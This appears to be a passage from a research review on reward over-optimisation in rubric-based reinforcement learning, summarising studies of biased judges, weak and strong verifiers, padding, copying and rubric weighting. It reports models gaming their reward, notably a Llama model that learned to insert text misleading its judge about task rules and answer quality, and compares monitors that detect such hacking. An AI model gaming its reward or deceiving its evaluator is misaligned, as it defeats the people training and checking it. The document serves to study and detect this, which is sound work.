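A quality score that told answers apart was not enough by itself, evidently because some reasoning read well without helping the executor. When the team added the reward model's score directly, without multiplying it by the uplift, the average was 51.5 per cent, the same as with the saturated judge.

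The researchers in this study observed compression in one judge but did not vary it. They give a single total for the 600 samples, without a breakdown by training step, so the judge may have scored this leniently from the start or become more lenient as the planner changed.

### Judges with a known bias

A saturated judge does little damage if nothing else influences its scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when something does. They model the judge's score as

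judge's score = gold reward + bias + noise

In their definition, a model is over-optimising (the paper's term is reward hacking) when the average bias rises during training while the gold reward stays level or falls. In an ordinary run, nobody can observe the three parts separately. The team therefore built a judge whose bias they knew:

proxy reward = clean score + α × b

The clean score comes from Qwen3.5-27B, which rates the answer against the rubric. In a separate request, the same model checks whether the answer has one particular feature, and b is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. The clean score stands in for the gold reward, but it also comes from an LLM judge and may have its own biases.

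The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on one feature at a time, using either an instruction-following dataset or HealthBench. In six of the eight combinations, the proxy reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following task and the fixed format in the health task. The team suspects that the model rarely produced these features in those tasks and would have needed longer training to discover them.

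The researchers dated the split to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The bonus thresholds ranged from 0.08 to 0.12, which correspond to 16 to 24 per cent of answers earning the bonus.

The table also gives an odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, before any of the runs had gone wrong. This is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. The last column gives the trained model's score on a benchmark for the same task. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on the instruction-following benchmark and 42.8 on the health one.

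| Task | Added bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instruction-following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instruction-following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
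| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

On instruction-following, all three biases left the model worse than before training. On health, only self-praise did, while the other two cancelled most of the improvement. The proxy reward can therefore rise while the model barely improves or gets worse, even when the bonus is the same size.

Within each task, the features that accompanied good answers early on were the first to take over. This resembles causal Goodhart, in which training reinforces successful answers along with whatever features happen to accompany them. The pattern comes from only six runs. Biases that started late could still do harm, since self-praise appeared last in both tasks and did the most damage.

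Changing α to 0.3 or 1.0 did not alter the order in which the biases appeared and hardly affected how fast they spread afterwards. In the fixed-format run, the share of high-scoring answers with the feature took about 140 steps to grow from 20 to 30 per cent, whatever the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the difficulty of the format, which Qwen3-4B produced in only 66 per cent of attempts when asked directly, compared with 95 to 100 per cent for the other features. GRPO's normalisation may also help explain why the bonus size mattered so little, since among answers with equal clean scores, a bonus of 0.3 produces the same advantages as one of 1.0.

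The experiment varied the size of the bias but not how tightly the clean scores were bunched, and the training curves show averages, not the spread within groups. The biases were also large: if clean scores run from 0 to 1, as the paper's thresholds suggest, an answer with a clean score of 0.6 and the feature the bias rewards scores higher than a perfect answer without it. A bias of this size can dominate training even if the judge separates good answers well. The experiment did not test whether a bias of 0.01 or 0.02 would also dominate when clean scores are nearly tied, as the plateau calculation predicts.

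### Finding the onset in training logs

Developers don't normally have a separate clean score to check against, so Wang and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent could find the onset using the rubric and an ordinary training log, which records the step, prompt, answer and total score. The agent compares answers from early and late in the run, proposes a feature that might be inflating the scores, and narrows down the step at which that feature became common. It can also write and run its own analysis code.

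Using Qwen3.5-plus, the agent detected the problem in all six runs, and its onset estimates differed from the reference by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the fixed-format run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301. However, the feature spread so gradually in that run that different thresholds put the onset anywhere from 301 to 443. General-purpose coding agents also flagged a problem in every run, with average errors between 33 and 70 steps.

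A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately, missed three of the six runs. Giving it the scores as well didn't help. A single fluent answer that ends by praising itself may look harmless, and the problem becomes obvious only when most of the later answers end the same way.

These results are less useful for early warning. The agent searched logs of completed runs, so it could use later answers to interpret earlier ones. All six runs in the comparison also contained over-optimisation, so the false-alarm rate could not be measured.

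### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the design of Gao and colleagues to test whether a better judge is harder to exploit. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, which they learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. The team used the smaller judges to train three language models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, then had the gold judge score the models' answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

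Every judge that scored without reasoning led to over-optimisation. Larger judges delayed it and allowed a higher peak in gold scores, but the scores still fell eventually. A KL penalty didn't prevent over-optimisation at any of the four strengths tried, from 0.001 to 0.1, and neither did rubrics that the gold judge wrote for each prompt. The judge providing the reward received the rubric as a numbered list and returned one overall score, so over-optimisation occurred even without adding up separate dimensions with fixed weights.

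The next table compares some of these judges. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, calculated on a fixed set of answers. An alpha of 100 would mean identical scores.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Over-optimisation, by the gold judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 85.1 | Yes |
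| 8B, brief reasoning | 79.9 | Yes |
| 4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, full reasoning | 89.3 | No |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers poorly predicted training results. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4B reasoning judge, yet gold scores kept rising only for models trained with the 4B judge. Reasoning length also mattered. The 8B judge with full reasoning wrote an average of 982 tokens before scoring, while the version with brief reasoning wrote 43.

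The gold scores of models trained on the full reasoning judges rose slowly at first, then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B judge and found that the scores rose because the answers contained text that misled the judge about what the task allowed and how good the answer was, instead of carrying out the user's request. The scoring prompt already included an instruction to mark down answers written to obtain a high score, and further changes to the prompt didn't stop the gold judge from giving such answers high scores.

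"No" in the last two rows of the table therefore means only that the gold judge did not detect a problem. On the prompts that the researchers inspected, the Llama model had become useless to users. The reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning, so they may have acquired its blind spots, in which case they would tend to overrate the same answers.

The weakness also appeared in an unrelated judge. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model scored 89.6 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. The two Qwen models trained in the same way scored much lower. Through trial and error, the 8-billion-parameter model had arrived at something very like adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues had not expected their own models to be capable of.

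### Whether the ceiling came first

Most of the models trained on judges without reasoning eventually reached an average score of 9, the maximum, and those trained on full reasoning judges came close. The scores must have been tightly bunched by then, since an average can't reach the maximum unless almost every answer does. The team used probability-weighted scores, like those of Girrbach and colleagues, but these finer scores didn't keep the models away from the top of the scale.

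Liu and colleagues observed this saturation but did not vary it, and their curves show the average score at each stage, not how scores were distributed within a group. The timing suggests that the ceiling didn't start the decline, because the gold scores began to fall while the training judge's scores were still rising. The models probably reached the ceiling by exploiting the judge. Compression may then have worsened the decline as GRPO magnified the small differences that remained, but average scores can't show whether this happened.

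A smaller experiment with pairwise judges gives more direct evidence that over-optimisation can happen without a ceiling. An 8-billion-parameter judge compared every answer in a group with the others, and each answer's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward in a group stays at about one half however good the answers are, and the rewards can't bunch at the top. The model trained on the judge without reasoning still over-optimised severely. With a reasoning judge, the gold scores and the model's Arena-Hard-V2 results rose again. The model scored 90.8 per cent on the benchmark's creative writing and 86.2 per cent on its difficult prompts, once more by misleading the judge. The team tried this with only one starting model, because pairwise judging took about six times as long.

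## Training runs: when the rubric rewards the wrong mixture

In most of the runs so far, training went wrong because the judge overrated answers. A judge that applies its rubric correctly can still reward the wrong answers if the rubric omits or underweights something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two causes, verifier failure and rubric-design limitations. The researchers trained the same model with a weak verifier and with a strong one, and checked whether the stronger verifier alone improved the answers.

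### A weak and a strong verifier

The team at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of machine-written rubrics. In a sample of 500 prompts, the rubrics had about 26 criteria each. The reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met, with weights fixed throughout training.

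In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings identical. To choose these two, the researchers had several candidates grade the untrained model's answers and compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92 per cent of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science, and when it disagreed, it was usually because it credited a criterion that the majority rejected. In science, it wrongly credited 20 per cent of the criteria and wrongly rejected 4 per cent.

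The three stronger models also served as a reference panel, which graded answers from each stage of training but did not affect the training reward. The panel's own reward counts a criterion as met only if all three judges credit it. Every judge received the whole rubric in one request, which made judges more lenient in tests by Liao and colleagues. This seems to have mattered little here, since agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points when the team had medical criteria graded one at a time.

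### Credits that the panel rejected

Every 25 steps, the model answered 300 test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training verifier credited at that point but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the entire panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

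Suppose the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight. If all three judges reject four of them and only two judges reject a fifth criterion, the rate is 40 per cent.

The rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. It showed no upward trend with GPT-OSS-120B, staying between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. The larger 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, trained on the medical prompts with the weak verifier, also started near 39 per cent and ended about 25 points higher.

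The starting rate is high, at 39 per cent, because the untrained model earned few correct credits. The verifier wrongly credits only one medical criterion in ten, but by the panel's count the model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria by weight, so false credits made up roughly a third of all the credits it received.

The increase during training is harder to interpret, because the rate can rise just from a fall in genuine credits. If every interval has 39 false credits while the number of genuine ones drops from 61 to 21, the rate goes from 39 to 65 per cent. But the reward curves show that false credits did accumulate. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising until the end of training or very near it, while the panel's levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450.

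Scores on HealthBench followed a similar course. The medical model trained with the weak verifier improved from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 per cent by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper says a quarter, which doesn't match its table.) With the strong verifier, the score reached 31.9 per cent and was 31.6 per cent at step 450. By this measure, over-optimisation against the weak verifier reversed only part of the improvement.

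To find out how the verifiers went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the logical fault behind each of 53,447 false credits. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three main types:

- Partial satisfaction (36 per cent): the criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some of them.
- Implicit content (35 per cent): the verifier treats a claim or explanation as present although the answer never states it.
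- Imprecise matching (29 per cent): the answer contains a related idea, or merely deals with the right topic, and the verifier accepts it in place of the specific claim.

The grading prompt already told the judges to credit a compound criterion only if the answer met every part, except for lists of examples. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The model trained here seems to have earned more and more false credits of the same kinds, unlike the Llama model that learned to mislead its judge.

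### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

Running a panel of three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalisation gap. The model in training writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable those same answers are under that model with and without the rubric:

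gap = mean of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the model's ordinary answers come to resemble those it writes with the rubric in view.

In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak verifiers, the gap stopped closing partway through training, a warning sign that didn't appear in the training verifier's own scores. Still, stopping at the right moment would have raised panel reward only slightly. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, at three model sizes, choosing the version with the highest verifier score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 per cent of panel reward, while choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13 per cent.

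In a check on this method, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on the medical prompts when its instructions included the rubric, about twice the weak-verifier run's best score without it. The model could evidently write most of what the rubrics required, but couldn't predict which points a particular rubric would contain.

The gap measures progress towards the answers the rubric rewards, so it can't show when the rubric rewards the wrong ones. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, while the answers got worse by another measure.

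### A better verifier and worse answers

That other measure was a comparison without rubrics. The three panel models compared the final model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. Without the rubric, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and gave an overall rating, and each pair appeared in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

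With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. The same judges gave both sets of verdicts, so a difference in their ability can't explain the conflict. Of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304.

| Rating without the rubric (1–7) | Before training | After training | Change |
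|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average length of the answers had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. They covered more of each question but contained more padding, digressions and false statements.

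Overall ratings without the rubric fell in the other three runs too. A stronger verifier made the decline smaller in both fields. (The medical figure for the strong verifier differs slightly from the one above, as the paper gives both.)

| Field | Verifier | Exploitation rate | Growth in answer length | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 39% rising to 65% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
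| Medicine | Strong | 15–21% | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science | Weak | 63% rising to 75% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science | Strong | 19–28% | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

The top of the scale did not limit scores in the strong-verifier medical run, at least on average. The panel found that the final model met only 43 per cent of the rubric by weight.

### Where the extra reward came from

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Presence-based criteria, such as listing at least three symptoms or advising the user to consult a healthcare provider, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to contain no false statements or to avoid something specific, carried 8.6 per cent. The researchers point out that it is much easier to list the facts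 an answer should contain than the ways it could mislead or ramble.

During training, the model met more of the presence-based criteria (42.5 per cent, up from 27.6) and slightly fewer of the absence-based ones (49.6 per cent, down from 51.6). The next table breaks this down. Its last column, which is not in the paper, shows each nominal weight multiplied by the change in the share of criteria met, expressed as a percentage of the total gain.

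| Type of criterion | Nominal weight | Met before | Met after | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic, item or fact | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% | 75% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 22% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 5% |
| Absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −1% |
| Other | 1.1% | 19.7% | 24.4% | less than 1% |

Disclaimers and absence-based criteria had nearly the same nominal weight, but disclaimers produced over a fifth of the gain and absence-based criteria produced none. A stock sentence advising the user to see a doctor is easy to learn and fits almost any medical answer. Even with more disclaimers, the judges' safety rating fell slightly. The amount of content grew, while style and communication contributed less to the gain than their nominal weight, so good presentation did not displace substance in this run.

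Missing penalties seem to have been a bigger problem for the rubrics than the weights on the existing criteria. For the answers that the trained model wrote, absence-based criteria would have needed about 88 per cent of the combined weight of the two classes before the untrained model scored higher, though a model trained with other weights would have written different answers. The absence-based criteria also missed much of what the judges disliked. After training, the model met slightly more of the criteria that check for correctness (39.1 per cent, up from 36.2), even though its rating for factual correctness fell by 0.85 points. A larger weight on those criteria would have rewarded the change.

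Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between presence-based criteria and worse answers as correlational. They followed each prompt through training and found that answers meeting more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). Absence-based criteria had no such association with length or the total number of claims. The researchers did not train a model with different weights or extra penalties, but name both as next steps. Some other pressure that lengthened the answers could have produced much the same correlations, because a longer answer has more chances to meet any presence-based criterion.

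They repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts with the same trained model. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1 per cent of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5 per cent on absence-based ones. Judging with the rubric and judging without it disagreed less often. Of 718 prompts without ties, the trained model won 68 per cent with the rubric, and the untrained model won 57 per cent without it. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

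Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects are consistent with the better balance of these rubrics. That balance may explain why the rubric-based verdicts were less favourable to the trained model. It can't explain the smaller drop in the overall rating, because the judges who gave that rating saw no rubric and the model had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics. The prompts are probably the reason for the smaller drop, as answers to them grew only 1.7 times longer.

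HealthBench is therefore a better check on the verifier than on the rubric. The strong-verifier model's HealthBench score rose by about ten percentage points during training, but judges that weren't given the rubric found its answers to the same prompts slightly worse than before.

### Whether the judges simply prefer short answers

"Rubric-free" is a somewhat misleading name for the second comparison, because the prompt lists the five qualities and describes what several of the ratings mean, much as a rubric would. One of the five is conciseness, and the prompt instructs the judges to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. The study therefore compares two mixtures of qualities, and someone who wants a thorough answer may not weigh the qualities as the second mixture does. The average change over the five qualities is −0.79 points. It is −0.26 without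 conciseness, and +0.11 for completeness and factual correctness alone.

The factual correctness rating also depends on length. A rating of 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a rating of 3 means three or four, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate can get a lower rating. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect did not rise (a correlation of −0.01). Ratings may therefore have fallen because the answers made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be wrong. Patients who read the longer answers would still encounter more false claims.

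The judges might also prefer shorter answers regardless of the prompt. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five older models and found no common preference on length. Two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, all three judges separately preferred the untrained model, on 68 to 73 per cent of prompts, and Gemini 3 Pro lowered its overall rating the most. The Gemini result is mild evidence against a bias towards brevity, because older Gemini models favoured longer answers, but newer versions may have different preferences. Most of Soumik's judges also favoured formatted text over plain prose, which would have helped the trained model if it used more formatting.

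Length alone doesn't explain the results of the four runs either. Answers lengthened more in the medical run with the strong verifier than in the science run with the weak one, but their overall rating fell less.

Human experts provide a partial check. They marked about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each field as pass or fail. Each model's agreement with them was measured by macro-F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, scored 80 in both, so the experts' labels give no reason to trust the panel more. Some of the 15 to 28 per cent of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-verifier runs may therefore have been correct. The labels also apply only to individual criteria, so they can't confirm that the untrained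 model's answers were better as a whole.

Finally, the team trained each configuration only once, so the confidence intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. A decline in all four main runs is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the decline and of the benefit from a stronger verifier could easily change with another random seed.

### Losses against known answers

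*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a task in which an exact verifier can score every explanation a model writes, so measuring the true score doesn't require a reference judge. Training on the true score for 150 steps raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Training instead on a check that could not detect padding raised the proxy reward to 0.940 but lowered the true score to 0.667. This confirms that a reward can favour padded explanations over better ones. An imperfect reward doesn't always do so, however. Training on an LLM judge in the same study raised the true score to 0.865, almost as high as training on the exact verifier did.

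*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a similar failure in a model trained to answer questions by searching. The reward summed points for correct answers, searching, citing sources and using the right format, and correctness was the hardest to earn. At step 500, the model gave the exact answer to about 27 per cent of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to about 20 per cent. The run collapsed at step 1,302 as answers grew too long, and again at step 1,416 after the developers doubled the length limit. They concluded that the structure of the reward caused the failure. This account covers one project and has no control run, but it matches what the theory predicts when some terms in a sum are easier to improve than others.

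*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) reports a more controlled test. It concerns retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers questions using passages found by a search system. Developers often evaluate such answers with judges that have no reference answer and check, for example, whether the passages support the answer. Nagori used GRPO and a related method, GDPO, to train models on word-based approximations of the judges' criteria that took little compute. The models learned to copy their passages word for word.

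On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known answers, the trained models averaged 21 per cent accuracy, down from 51 per cent before training. A copied passage didn't count as correct unless the model also stated an answer itself. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). A judge that checked only whether the passages supported the text would still have rated the copied answers as highly faithful. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used measure of this kind, also returned no score for 28 to 41 per cent of the answers from models that copied heavily, so its average left those answers out.

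Nagori also tested two attempted remedies, cleaning and a saturating penalty for bad formatting (one whose effect levels off), in all four combinations, with the same six random seeds for each. With cleaning alone, the copy rate was 0.27, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.99. The penalty may have soon become the same for nearly every answer in a group, which would have increased the effective weight of the copying reward. The experiment shows that the penalty increased copying, but not that it did so in this way.

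Copying reappeared under every tested reward weighting that gave credit for overlap between the answer and the passages. It also reappeared in three model families and on a general-knowledge benchmark. Copying did not always ruin the answer. When a model stated its conclusion first and copied afterwards, the conclusion was unaffected and the copied text only added clutter. Models that repeated the question inside tags also kept their accuracy.

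*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found a related weakness in FactGRPO, which rewards a model for factually supported claims. The reward includes a relevance term, but it contributes little, so true but irrelevant claims raise the reward, and the model learned to add them.

Penalising a shortcut directly can create another. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a penalty on copied text reduced copying, but the model began to refuse more questions. Of its 3,821 refusals, 47.2 per cent were on questions that the passages answered at least in part. Under the other training methods in the comparison, 79 to 94 per cent of refusals were on questions that the passages did not answer.

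## Experiments that change the scale or the weights

If bunched scores or fixed weights cause over-optimisation, changing them should produce better models. Several teams have tried this, mostly in GRPO runs with a rubric and an LLM judge, but few changed only one thing. For example, a new criterion can break ties near the top of the scale, shift the effective weights and fill a gap in the rubric at once.

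### Criteria that separate very good answers

Zhang and colleagues concluded that errors among the best answers matter most, so they tried to write rubrics that could tell those answers apart. The model in training rarely produces excellent answers, so they took examples from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. It then received the rubric with two example answers and added or rewrote criteria to capture the differences between them. A longer version repeats this step, each time using the two answers from a pool that score highest under the current rubric.

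One prompt describes a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric also gave points for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for mentioning other nerves that the clot might affect. Only one answer included these points, so the scores became 25/27 and 22/27, or 0.93 and 0.81. Both criteria that separated the answers are presence-based, and in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, such criteria accompanied longer and worse answers. The prompt for GPT-4.1 did include a warning against rubrics made up entirely of "the response mentions A" items. It also included a suggestion that a model should fail about half of the criteria, which leaves room below the maximum score.

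The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier and the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. They compared rubrics refined with pairs of good answers (from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), pairs of very good answers (from Gemini 2.5 Pro), or pairs from a varied pool of 16 strong models. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the fully trained version of the same model. All figures in the table are percentages.

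| Rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One very good pair | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four very good pairs | 31.4 | 33.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four very good and varied pairs | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

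Win rates on two sets of general prompts also rose, from 31.3 to 39.7 per cent on one and from 29.7 to 35.1 per cent on the other. Access to strong answers doesn't explain these gains by itself, because the model won only 25.8 per cent of the health comparisons and 26.0 per cent of the finance ones when the team trained it to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers directly.

The last two columns show how often the rubric and GPT-4.1 ranked the same answer higher. The strong answers came from Qwen3-8B and the weaker ones from the untrained base model. One very good pair improved accuracy by 5.5 points among strong answers but by only 0.5 points among weaker ones, which fits the theory that the gains come from the top of the scale. But Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so these figures combine the effect of fewer ties with that of more accurate rankings. The final rubric's 7.6-point gain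 among strong answers could come from splitting another 15 per cent of the pairs at random. Random splits would be unlikely to improve the trained model, so some of the new distinctions were probably real.

In longer runs, win rate and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell rapidly for models trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair. When the rubrics were refined with four varied pairs, the decline came much later. Better criteria near the top of the scale delayed over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

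The refinements did more than break ties, so the experiment doesn't show that reduced compression caused the whole gain. In health, about 9 per cent of the changes adjusted the weights or the scoring method, and nearly 7 per cent added penalties or prohibitions. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that disagreements between rubric writer and judge would not obscure the comparison, but it means the win rates partly measure how well the trained model learned GPT-4.1's preferences.

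In a side experiment, the team trained a conventional reward model on GPT-4.1's preferences, first using only the base model's own answers and then adding answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With those added, the health win rate rose from 26.8 to 30.7 per cent, but the HealthBench score stayed at about 30 per cent. With the refined rubrics, both measures improved, and the HealthBench score rose from 30.0 to 35.1 per cent. That rise is better evidence of real progress than the win rate because physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria.

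Another way to spread high scores is to give more weight to criteria that few answers meet. With equal weights, an answer that passes seven of eight checks scores 0.875. The InfraBench benchmark weights checks by pass rate, and such an answer can drop to about 0.53, so the check it failed carries about 47 per cent of the weight.

This has less effect in GRPO than the size of the drop suggests. If some answers in a group pass everything and the others fail only that check, the advantages are the same whether failing it lowers the score by 0.125 or 0.47. The weighting matters when answers fail different checks. Failing one of the seven easier checks would lower the score by about 0.08 on average, compared with 0.47 for the hard one, whereas with equal weights both failures lower it by the same amount. But a check that few answers pass isn't necessarily important. It may be badly worded or require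 something the user doesn't need.

### Explicit and implicit aggregation

In an early test of fixed weights, Gunjal and colleagues compared explicit aggregation (a fixed weighted sum) with implicit aggregation (one overall rating from the judge). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, it improved the HealthBench score by a relative 31 per cent at most, and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7 per cent. They note that fixed weighted sums offer more control but can be brittle and difficult to tune.

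Implicit aggregation did well with only ten possible rewards, so a coarse scale evidently need not prevent learning. The comparison is weaker evidence about weights, because the judge could also consider faults that were not on the checklist, and it read all the criteria together instead of ruling on each one. GPT-4o-mini provided the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, which may have inflated those scores. The multiple-choice results depend much less on a judge.

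A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the weights. The researchers trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with machine-written rubrics and tested them on 1,000 others. The score was 37.2 per cent with complete rubrics, 38.8 without the labels that marked criteria as Essential, Important and so on, 37.2 without the Pitfall criteria, and 34.9 with only the Essential criteria. The paper also reports 35.9 per cent for what appears to be the same set-up as the complete rubrics, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. In this experiment, telling the judge how important each criterion was made no clear difference, much as Wainer and Dawes might have predicted.

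The choice of criteria seems to matter more. Gunjal and colleagues also tried the same four equally weighted criteria for every prompt: correctness, completeness, concision and practical helpfulness. This resembles the common practice of scoring every answer on a few broad dimensions, and it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The researchers think this is because generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes that answers to it tend to contain.

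### Weights that allow for overlap

Adding more criteria helps less if they all measure nearly the same thing. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, express this as a bound on how often a rubric prefers the wrong answer of two. They treat each criterion as a vote for one of the answers. The edge μₖ of criterion k measures how far its votes lean towards the better answer on average, and the covariance matrix Σ describes the size of the errors in the votes and how they vary together. With weights w,

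probability of a wrong preference ≤ exp(−½ × (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

The numerator is the square of the combined edge, and the denominator is the variance of the combined error. The bound requires every criterion to favour the better answer on average and very large errors to be rare.

If m criteria have equal weights, edges and variances, and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, the bound is the same as for

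m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent criteria. With ρ = 0.3, seven criteria are worth 2.5 independent ones and twenty are worth 3.0. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. A rubric can therefore become much longer without telling answers apart much better.

The best weights depend on the edges, which developers can't calculate without knowing which answers are better. The covariances need no such labels, so Shen and colleagues use weights proportional to

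Σ^(−1/2) × 1

where 1 is a vector of ones. Suppose three criteria have equal variances, two of them have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. Their weights are then 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The overlapping pair still has more influence than the single criterion, but less than with equal weights.

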